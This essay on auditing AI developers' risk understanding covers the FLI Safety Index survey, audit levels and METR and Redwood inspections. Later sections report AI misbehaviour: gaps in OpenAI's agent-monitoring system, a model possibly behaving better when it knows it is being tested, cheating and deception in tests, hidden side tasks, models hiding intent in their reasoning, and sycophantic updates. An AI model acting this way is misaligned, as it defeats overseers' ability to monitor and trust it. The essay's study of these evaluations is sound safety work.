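The audit system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, risked losing it if they filed a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit when a proper one cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

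The researchers sent independent technicians to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians found that 59% did. Even if auditors had passed every factory within the limit, they must also have passed about 88% of those above it. A factory within the limit was therefore at most about 1.13 times as likely to pass as one above it (the likelihood ratio), so a pass was almost no evidence of compliance.

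The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians rechecked 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

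| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories just under the particulate limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Factories just under the particulate limit, according to technicians | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut theirs the most.

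Since the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the money helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

Rechecking a fifth of an auditor's work is a strong deterrent. If technicians have an independent 20% chance of rechecking each visit, an auditor who fakes the readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. A regulator could do something similar for AI by assigning auditors to developers and having someone else rerun a random sample of the safety tests. That would work for test results, but nobody can remeasure a company's understanding in the same way.

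### What AI changes

AI makes most of these methods easier. Boilerplate answers used to be fairly easy to recognise because they were vague and fitted the question badly. Suppliers can now buy software that drafts questionnaire answers from their policies and previous replies, and a language model can make an empty answer sound specific. Polished answers may therefore become as uninformative as the freelance proposals that Galdin and Silbert studied.

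A live conversation is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. In 2025 a start-up called Cluely began selling an assistant that follows a video call and suggests what the user should say. An assessor can't easily tell whether an engineer is remembering a decision or reading a suggested answer. Meeting in person, or asking the engineer to demonstrate something, would make such an assistant harder to use.

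An AI developer could go further and give such an assistant access to its internal messages and test records. The assistant might then correctly explain why a team chose a particular pass mark, even if the person reading out the explanation had never thought about it. In a sense the company does have the knowledge, but an assessor needs to find out whether the people who approved the release had it when they decided. The best evidence of that is a record from the time.

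Records are also easier to invent now. Faking two years of minutes for a safety committee used to mean writing them all and keeping the details consistent. A language model can do most of that in an afternoon. Assessors can be careless with the same tools. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government after an assurance review of a welfare compliance system, which it had prepared with help from a language model, was found to cite sources that didn't exist.

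The Gujarat auditors invented readings without help from AI, and rechecking exposed the fabrication. Rechecking should still work against invented evidence where someone can repeat the measurement, but it's much less useful for a claim about what a committee discussed last year.

### When going through the motions helps

There is a reasonable case for safety work that is at first done for show. Rae and Provan argue that organisations may need it to make sense of safety in an uncertain world, and that they couldn't convince others to let them operate without it. People who have to write down a procedure may also notice that they don't have one, and they can keep following a required practice after the inspection is over.

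Hospital accreditation provides the most evidence. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation was harmful overall. The studies that found lower death rates covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of these compared hospitals that followed the standards closely with hospitals that did not, and the first group may already have been better run.

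In South Korea, fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke after their hospitals gained accreditation. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* also reports lower death rates at hospitals that met the standards for patient care, as we'd expect if accreditation improved treatment. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so general progress in medicine could explain some of the fall.

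A 2024 study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, used a stronger design, with a comparison group, and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital may even have increased, though the reason is unclear. Accredited hospitals might have started to receive sicker patients, but that would not easily explain why deaths from heart attacks also rose, since heart attack patients are seriously ill anyway.

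Responsible Care may also have done some good indirectly. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it was non-members whose cuts sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that hadn't joined. Other pressures could have had the same effect.

Compliance seems most likely to lead to real practice when the requirement concerns people's daily work and they have to investigate something to meet it. An engineer at an AI developer who has to report how many alerts the safety monitor raised last month might discover that nobody reads them. That benefit disappears if an AI tool fills in the form from last year's answers.

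## What have questionnaires sent to AI developers shown?

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine AI developers. Five replied, and the Institute published their answers with the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. The Institute wants the Index to help policymakers and the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", which is close to telling whether a developer understands its risks or is only making a show of compliance.

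The Institute chose seven experts on AI safety and governance to grade the companies in six subjects, such as risk assessment and current harms. The experts used the survey answers and public material, mostly the companies' own documents. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six subject grades.

| Company | Answered the 2026 survey | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
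| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | No | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Little changed between the two editions. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in the winter edition were above a C, and that every company got a D or an F for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future AI. In summer 2026 the best grade in that category was a D+. Small changes in grades are hard to interpret because the Institute added two indicators and one expert between editions, which could alter a company's grade even if the company did nothing differently.

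The Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also finds it difficult to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely publishes little. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

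### What the 35 questions ask for

The questions fall into three groups according to what someone would need in order to answer them.

| What the respondent needs | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policies | 19 | Which forms of retaliation does the whistleblowing policy prohibit? |
| A fact that records could confirm | 14 | How long did outside testers have access to the model before release? |
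| A plan or an opinion | 2 | Is there a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe? |

A few questions could go in a different group without changing the overall pattern. Sixteen of the 19 policy questions are about whistleblowing, and a lawyer with the right documents could answer all of them without knowing anything about AI.

The factual questions are much better. An auditor with access to contracts and test records could check most of the answers, and a company that had never arranged outside tests would have to lie or admit it. (Z.ai admitted it.)

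None of the survey's 35 questions covers how the company's models could cause harm, what results it expects from its next tests or what it does not know. The survey therefore leaves out three of the four abilities that make up risk understanding and only partly covers the fourth, acting on what one knows, so a completed form is not evidence that a company understands its risks. However, the Institute designed the survey to fill gaps in what companies publish, and the experts could also read the companies' own reports on their safety tests.

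### Five boxes about emergencies

One question lists five elements of an emergency response and asks companies to tick those they have:

- The company can return all users to an earlier model within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly restrict what a model does, such as browsing the web, and has tested this too.
- It has held a full live drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
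- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

Z.ai appears to have ticked all five, though it has no published safety framework and reported "10+" technical staff on its safety team. Its answers could still be true. Chinese rules require AI providers to deal with unlawful content and report it to the authorities, which is one reason to have a response plan, and staff outside the safety team could be on the duty roster. But the question listed every detail, so the respondent could have ticked the boxes knowing only that doing so would look good.

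The first tick also needs a qualification, because Z.ai releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its leading models, and anyone can download and run them. The company can replace the model on its own servers within 12 hours, but it can't take back the copies other people have downloaded. Someone at Z.ai who had thought through an emergency would probably have mentioned this in the comments box.

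OpenAI ticked only "other" and explained that it can withdraw a model quickly and had done so in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. This is good evidence, because the public saw both the update and its withdrawal. But OpenAI did not mention a live drill, a named commander or government contacts, so a reader can't tell whether it lacks these or just left them out.

Anthropic also chose "other" and sent links to its safety framework, a compliance document and its transparency page. The compliance document provides for an "AI Incident Commander", which is part of the answer, but readers have to find it themselves.

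OpenAI's one example is better evidence than Z.ai's five ticks, even though it is also evidence that OpenAI released a faulty update. A rater who only counted ticks would give Z.ai five points and the other two none. The Institute didn't count ticks, and it gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment. But it listed "meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths, apparently because of answers that nobody had checked.

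### When the comments tell a different story

Companies' written comments on the survey were often more useful than the boxes they ticked. For example, the Institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through final safety testing. Google DeepMind ticked the option saying that it had changed the model but documented all the changes. In its comment, however, it wrote that its published summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It referred instead to a fuller report on the previous model. The Institute's grading sheet includes the ticked answer but not the comment, so an expert who read only the sheet would have thought that Google had disclosed all the changes.

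Z.ai answered that it had released the version it tested. But it has published no details of any tests for dangerous abilities and has no safety framework that defines the final tests, so its answer could be true if it had run almost any test.

Companies also rated how far they had implemented their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "implementation in progress". These answers are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a less demanding framework is easier to implement. For example, Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would pause development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second version it said it might do so, and the current version has no such commitment.

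The form also asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to list what was missing and say when they expected to finish. Anthropic and Meta both left this blank. A list of unfinished work would have been more informative than the rating.

Asked about AGI, OpenAI and Meta said they had published a plan, while Anthropic and Z.ai said they had an internal one. The Institute's staff read the public documents and found no explicit strategy from OpenAI for keeping AGI under control, and no existential safety strategy from Meta. The staff want plans that are highly likely to solve the central problems, which is a demanding standard, and OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody has such a plan yet. But the companies' answers did not reveal these gaps, which the staff found only by reading the documents.

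### Two revealing answers from OpenAI

OpenAI gave the best evidence of understanding, though its reply looks bad at first. The Institute asked whether companies had tested what their models could do after someone retrained them for a dangerous task, such as designing biological agents. OpenAI said it had not done so for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI then explained that, because it does not release GPT-5.5's weights, it considered it more appropriate to test a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It had run the retraining tests for both biology and hacking on gpt-oss, whose weights it did release. This explanation connects the choice of test to a particular way the model could cause harm, which is the first of the four abilities.

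Z.ai appears to have ticked "partial" for the same question, and to have tested only for deception and autonomy. Anyone can retrain the models whose weights Z.ai releases. By OpenAI's reasoning, the lack of retraining tests for biology and hacking is therefore a more serious gap at Z.ai than at OpenAI, even though "partial" looks better than OpenAI's "none". A scorer would miss this without knowing which companies release their weights and why it matters.

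The Institute also asked companies whether they agreed with three principles for keeping readable and honest the written reasoning that many models produce before they reply. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model that is rewarded or punished for what it writes there may learn to hide them. Z.ai endorsed two of the principles and OpenAI endorsed one. Endorsing a principle requires no action, so we can learn little about either company from these answers.

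But OpenAI added that it had discovered it accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It said it had corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Institute had only asked whether OpenAI agreed with a principle, but OpenAI came close to answering the earlier hard question about a surprising result and what changed afterwards. OpenAI had already published an account of the mistake in May, so the survey did not uncover it.

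### What an honest answer costs

The Institute asked whether outside testers finished testing before or after many teams inside the company began using the model. OpenAI said after, and Meta said before. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also arranged outside tests but did not say when these finished.

OpenAI's admission means that its staff were widely using the model before outsiders had finished looking for dangers. This matters because a new model usually first works on long tasks with real consequences during internal use. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. It did not give this advice to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although they may also have used models widely before outside testing was finished and not disclosed it.

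OpenAI also said it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests show a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The Institute recommended that it adopt one. This resembles the problem with Leapfrog's hospital grades, where a hospital could do worse by admitting a gap than by declining to answer.

The penalty was much milder here because human experts, unlike Leapfrog's formula, can take frankness into account. OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment, a C+. Still, a company lawyer who read the recommendations would notice that vague answers attracted less criticism. When the Institute asked Anthropic which safeguards it requires for internal use, the company described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use, without committing to any specific ones.

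Follow-up questions produced more informative answers. The Institute first asked whether independent organisations had tested the model, defining independent as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all said yes. When the Institute then asked about each organisation's ties, OpenAI, which had named eight organisations, stated that only three had no financial ties to it: METR and the government institutes of the United States and Britain. METR had not directly tested GPT-5.5, so only two of the organisations that did test it clearly met the definition.

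Google DeepMind acknowledged that it pays its testers, but said that the payment never depends on their conclusions. The Gujarat audits are a reason to ask who pays, although paid testers can do honest work and most outside testers need funding. If the questionnaire had asked only the first question, the four answers would have been similar.

### Mistakes in the published answers

Readers can't always trust the Institute's record of the answers. In the published survey table, Google DeepMind's comment about Gemini also appears under OpenAI's name, although the grading sheet records that OpenAI released the same version it had tested. The grading sheet describes Google's framework as still being implemented, but Google had claimed it was fully implemented. The summary of results calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing of its outside tests, but the grading sheet includes Meta's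 answer.

These copying errors are ordinary in a document that covers nine companies and 37 indicators, but copying should be the easiest part of the exercise, and the errors affected some of its most informative questions. The Institute could catch most of them by sending each company its grading sheet before the experts see it.

### What silence means

The companies that answer the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index survey have changed between editions. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that only three of seven companies replied for the July 2025 edition: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies, including xAI, had taken part that winter. In 2026, Meta replied but xAI did not.

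Anthropic did not answer the questionnaire for the July 2025 edition and still came first, so a company that doesn't answer may still have something to report. xAI did not answer in 2026, and there are several possible reasons. SpaceX bought the company that February, and whoever used to fill in the form may have left. Managers may have decided that the survey wasn't worth the effort, or they may have had less to report. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but they based that finding on other material, and the missing form adds very little to it.

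In summer 2026, the five companies that answered took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. One explanation is that companies that take safety seriously are also more willing to answer questions about it. Another is that the answers gave the experts more to reward. Completing the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so it directly accounts for part of the relationship. Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba Cloud, which did not, by only 0.01 points.

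When the Institute scores whistleblowing policies, its staff rate 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, and give a feature 0 if they have no information about it. This avoids Leapfrog's mistake, but it treats a private policy almost like a missing one. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it scored 0.5. Google also keeps its policy private but described it in the survey, and scored 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7.

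A good policy does not guarantee that a company treats its employees well, either. Meta scored 10 out of 10 for its list of prohibited forms of retaliation, but the experts criticised it for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company. A questionnaire about the policy would not have revealed this.

### Do the grades reward openness more than safety?

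One objection to the Index is that a company can raise its grades by publishing more, without making its models safer. Information sharing is one of the six subjects and counts for a sixth of the overall grade. Publishing more can also raise grades in other subjects, because the experts can hardly give credit for tests they don't know about. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment, and any of them would have got the same grade if it had run excellent tests in secret.

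The published grades allow a rough check of whether the Index measures only openness. With an A counted as 4 and an F as 0, the companies' grades for information sharing correlate at 0.94 with their grades for risk assessment, 0.93 with those for safety frameworks and 0.79 with those for current harms. The current harms grade is based partly on lawsuits, accidents and outside tests of the models, none of which a company can improve just by publishing a document. If the Index measured only openness, we would expect the correlation with current harms to be much weaker.

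This is only modest support for the Index. With nine companies, the 95% interval for the last correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.95. An expert impressed by a company's openness might also have judged its harms more kindly.

Openness was not always enough to earn a good grade. Meta answered the survey and published a detailed safety report on its latest model, but got a D− for current harms. One expert cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey but got a C−, helped by good results on safety tests.

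Disclosure also lets experts notice which tests are missing. The Institute found that no company had run a controlled trial to test whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, and one outside trial had included an earlier Google model. The experts could spot this gap only because the companies publish enough about their tests to compare one model with the next.

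A few indicators have little to do with openness or safety practices. One is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, and no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. A signature may reflect sincere concern, but it doesn't show whether the company knows how its own models could fail.

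### Would agreement between ratings help?

Buyers and regulators can also consult other questionnaires and ratings. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, for example, asks developers about seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes every submission in full and released a report comparing them in September 2025.

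According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted nothing. The absence of the three Chinese companies means less because they are not based in G7 countries. Publishing the answers makes it possible to catch a company that tells different audiences different things, which is an advantage over a private supplier questionnaire. But comparing answers can't establish that the practices they describe exist.

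The three companies that submitted answers are also the top three in the AI Safety Index. The Index counts participation in the Hiroshima process as one of its indicators, so the two results are not independent.

The non-profit SaferAI also rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. The Future of Life Institute bases its framework grades on SaferAI's list of indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI collected, but its own experts do the scoring. Agreement between the two rankings would suggest that different people judge the same documents in similar ways, as in the SPICE trials, but not that the companies follow their frameworks.

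The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent, but it covers only disclosure. In 2025 IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, the leading AI developers were in the middle, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. xAI did badly in both indexes. The Future of Life Institute does not grade IBM, because IBM does not train the most capable models. IBM's high score is useful to a customer who wants to know how IBM built a model, but it is little evidence of whether IBM could manage the dangers of a much more capable one.

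These ratings all depend heavily on what companies choose to publish or write on a form. Three good ratings based on the same documents, like 35 answers from one compliance writer, are not independent evidence, so they should raise an assessor's confidence only slightly more than one good rating would.

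## What do interviews and inspections inside AI companies add?

A few outsiders have seen much more than the documents and forms behind the public ratings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers from METR and other organisations read confidential reports at Anthropic and OpenAI, questioned staff and sometimes inspected internal systems. They learned things that no form had revealed, but the companies largely decided what the researchers could see and publish.

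### What interviews are for at each level of an audit

The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues has four AI Assurance Levels, from limited assurance (level 1) to very high assurance (level 4). Auditors interview staff at all four assurance levels, but for different reasons.

| Level | Interviews | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key staff explain how the company is governed and who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
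| 2 | Staff in safety, security, policy and product teams explain how the company makes decisions in practice | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Auditors can interview all relevant staff, and can read internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| 4 | Auditors can interview staff at short notice | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

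Auditors learn little from a level 1 interview beyond what an organisation chart shows. Dogwood, the invented developer with a safety framework copied from a template, could explain its reporting lines as well as any other developer. At level 2, auditors can compare what people say with release checklists and records of decisions. If the checklist requires the safety team's approval, they can ask a product engineer what happened the last time the team hesitated to give it. At level 3, the company can no longer limit interviews to its best spokesperson, and at level 4, staff also have little time to agree on a story.

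The higher audit levels are mainly designed to detect concealment rather than a lack of understanding. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best methods for making models behave as intended. Auditors could confirm everything a company said and still share its mistaken beliefs about what its model might do.

Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, by the proposal's very rough estimate. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best that anyone was doing. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

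### Judging a company by one system

Auditors can be right about the system they examined and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditors examine the best-known model, while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
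- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together.
- The company protects its public product well, but not the computers that store its models.

Cedar, the hypothetical developer that copied its rival's filter, would cause the second error if it gave its model a web browser after the auditors left.

Sampling makes the first error likely. If a developer has 20 AI systems and one has poor controls, auditors who examine four at random have only a 20% chance of including it. Interviews can improve those odds with little effort, because engineers often know which internal tools have the broadest permissions and the fewest checks. A list the company prepared for the auditors might leave those tools out.

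The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has argued for narrower assessments. In these, a few specialists can test one claim thoroughly before the next model makes the answer obsolete, and the company has to reveal fewer secrets. But it matters who chooses the claim, because a company will prefer one it expects to be confirmed.

### What OpenAI wrote about its monitoring and what inspectors found

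OpenAI uses a monitoring system to detect misbehaviour by the AI agents that its staff use. In spring 2026 the company told the Future of Life Institute, for the AI Safety Index, that this monitoring covered all standard internal deployments of coding agents.

That summer, OpenAI let two outside researchers test the system for three weeks. One was from METR and the other from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several vulnerabilities in the system and gaps in its coverage.

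OpenAI's answer and this finding can both be true. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much activity was eligible for monitoring: 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty, for agents that staff ran on OpenAI's stronger models through a more general interface. OpenAI's answer was about standard coding agents, so it could be true without covering the others. The system was also changing. Rein and Kaufman describe it as it was on and before 21 July, several weeks after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence.

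A reader who took "all standard coding agents" to mean "all agents" would have been badly wrong. The Institute might have prevented this misreading by asking what share of all agent activity the system covered and how OpenAI had measured it. But OpenAI may not have known, since two researchers with access to the code could only narrow the figure for the other agents to a range 19 percentage points wide.

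Coverage also doesn't measure whether a monitor detects misbehaviour in the activity it checks. A company could truthfully report 100% coverage by a monitor that misses most of the misbehaviour that matters.

The public account doesn't show which things the researchers learned from interviews and which they learned by reading code. The studies of bank examiners have the same problem. The interviews probably helped the researchers find their way around the software, since three weeks is very little time to understand a large company's code. Finding the flaws through interviews alone would have been much harder, because staff can't describe a flaw they don't know about.

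OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it actually uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR has not checked this, and it did not measure how much the expanded system covers. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These claims also come from the company itself, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.

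Anthropic let a METR researcher carry out a similar three-week exercise on some of its monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reports that this exercise also found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. It would be a mistake to rank either company below one that has never allowed an inspection, or to treat a questionnaire that reports no vulnerabilities as evidence that there are none, because vulnerabilities can go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

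### METR's questions about Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines that argument using evidence the public did not have, including a draft of an internal critique and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. METR also asked for more information on over two dozen points, in a shared chat channel and comments on the document.

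METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims it assessed. It rated the information sufficient for all 14 claims where that rating applied, so an assessor who checked only whether Anthropic had supplied enough evidence would have missed most of METR's objections.

METR had two main objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have realised Anthropic was testing its behaviour and behaved better than usual. This worried METR more because the model had cheated and deceived in other tests. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

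Much of that evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees believed the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR points out that three had originally thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

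Follow-up questions made the World Management Survey's interviews more informative, and these five people may simply have misunderstood what "replacement" meant. But METR suspects that they may also have felt pressure to change their minds, and it did not have enough detail about the follow-up to judge. If Anthropic questioned only the five who gave the worrying answer, it could not have caught similar misunderstandings among the 11 who said no. An outsider could easily fix this by following up with all 16 and recording their answers before and after.

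METR's objections also test two of the four abilities that make up risk understanding. METR complained that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks the model could complete. It also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Anthropic's revision in March satisfied METR on the second point, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones in all. This shows that Anthropic could improve its argument under questioning, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic had understood these points before METR raised them.

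Some of the most useful answers were admissions. Anthropic had published results from a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more likely to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. This was sensible because it treated the error as evidence about the quality of Anthropic's work, without assuming that companies that admit no errors have made none.

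Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it, and METR says that the only change it made for confidentiality was to reword one minor issue. But readers can't know whether METR would have been able to publish a much harsher review, and METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. METR's confidence in its conclusion also rested partly on evidence from outside the review, because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

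METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied more on conversation, drawing on calls with key employees as well as written answers. METR started with a written checklist like the one OpenAI completed for GPT-5, then asked for details where the answers or documents left doubts. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the tests behind it. Outsiders can see from the public checklist that METR asked good questions, but they can't judge Anthropic's answers, which are not public.

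### What staff can tell an outsider

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

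Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control. The team can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (Mowshowitz quotes these terms).

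The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one engineer can be wrong or out of date and OpenAI would not want a casual remark to appear as an official finding. But it means that the answers OpenAI would least like to confirm can reach the public only if other evidence supports them. Interviews then mainly help Apollo decide where to look, which is still valuable. If someone mentions an abandoned test, for example, Apollo knows which records to request.

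Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter exercise, lasting six weeks from early December. Transluce is not taking payment, which avoids the main problem with the auditors in Gujarat. But OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public could therefore make the first abstraction error on Brundage and colleagues' list even if Transluce does not. To its credit, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

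Staff also have to feel safe enough to speak. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

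The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

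Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared or which procedure they broke. Companies need rules about confidential information and would probably give evaluators less access without them. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make interviews less informative. An engineer who saw three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them reportedly over contact with an evaluator, has good reason to tell the next evaluator less. The three researchers fear that what OpenAI said about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

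A METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood interviewed OpenAI's staff before the dismissals became public. The assessors who arrived in the autumn may find staff more guarded, though nobody has measured this. A company could help staff speak openly by telling them in writing, before an assessment, which subjects they may discuss and that honest answers won't count against them.

Whistleblower laws offer staff only partial protection. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. This covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. So an engineer who reveals a danger in an interview may have less protection than one who reports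 the same facts to the attorney general. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Who can demand answers

Everything METR, Apollo and Transluce have seen depended on a company's consent. Governments have some power to demand answers without it.

| Law | What developers must provide | Interviews with staff | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and other information that the European Commission requests, and access to the model for evaluation | No specific power to require them for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
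| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models | Not part of the law's routine reporting | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of safety incidents | Not part of the law's routine reporting | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

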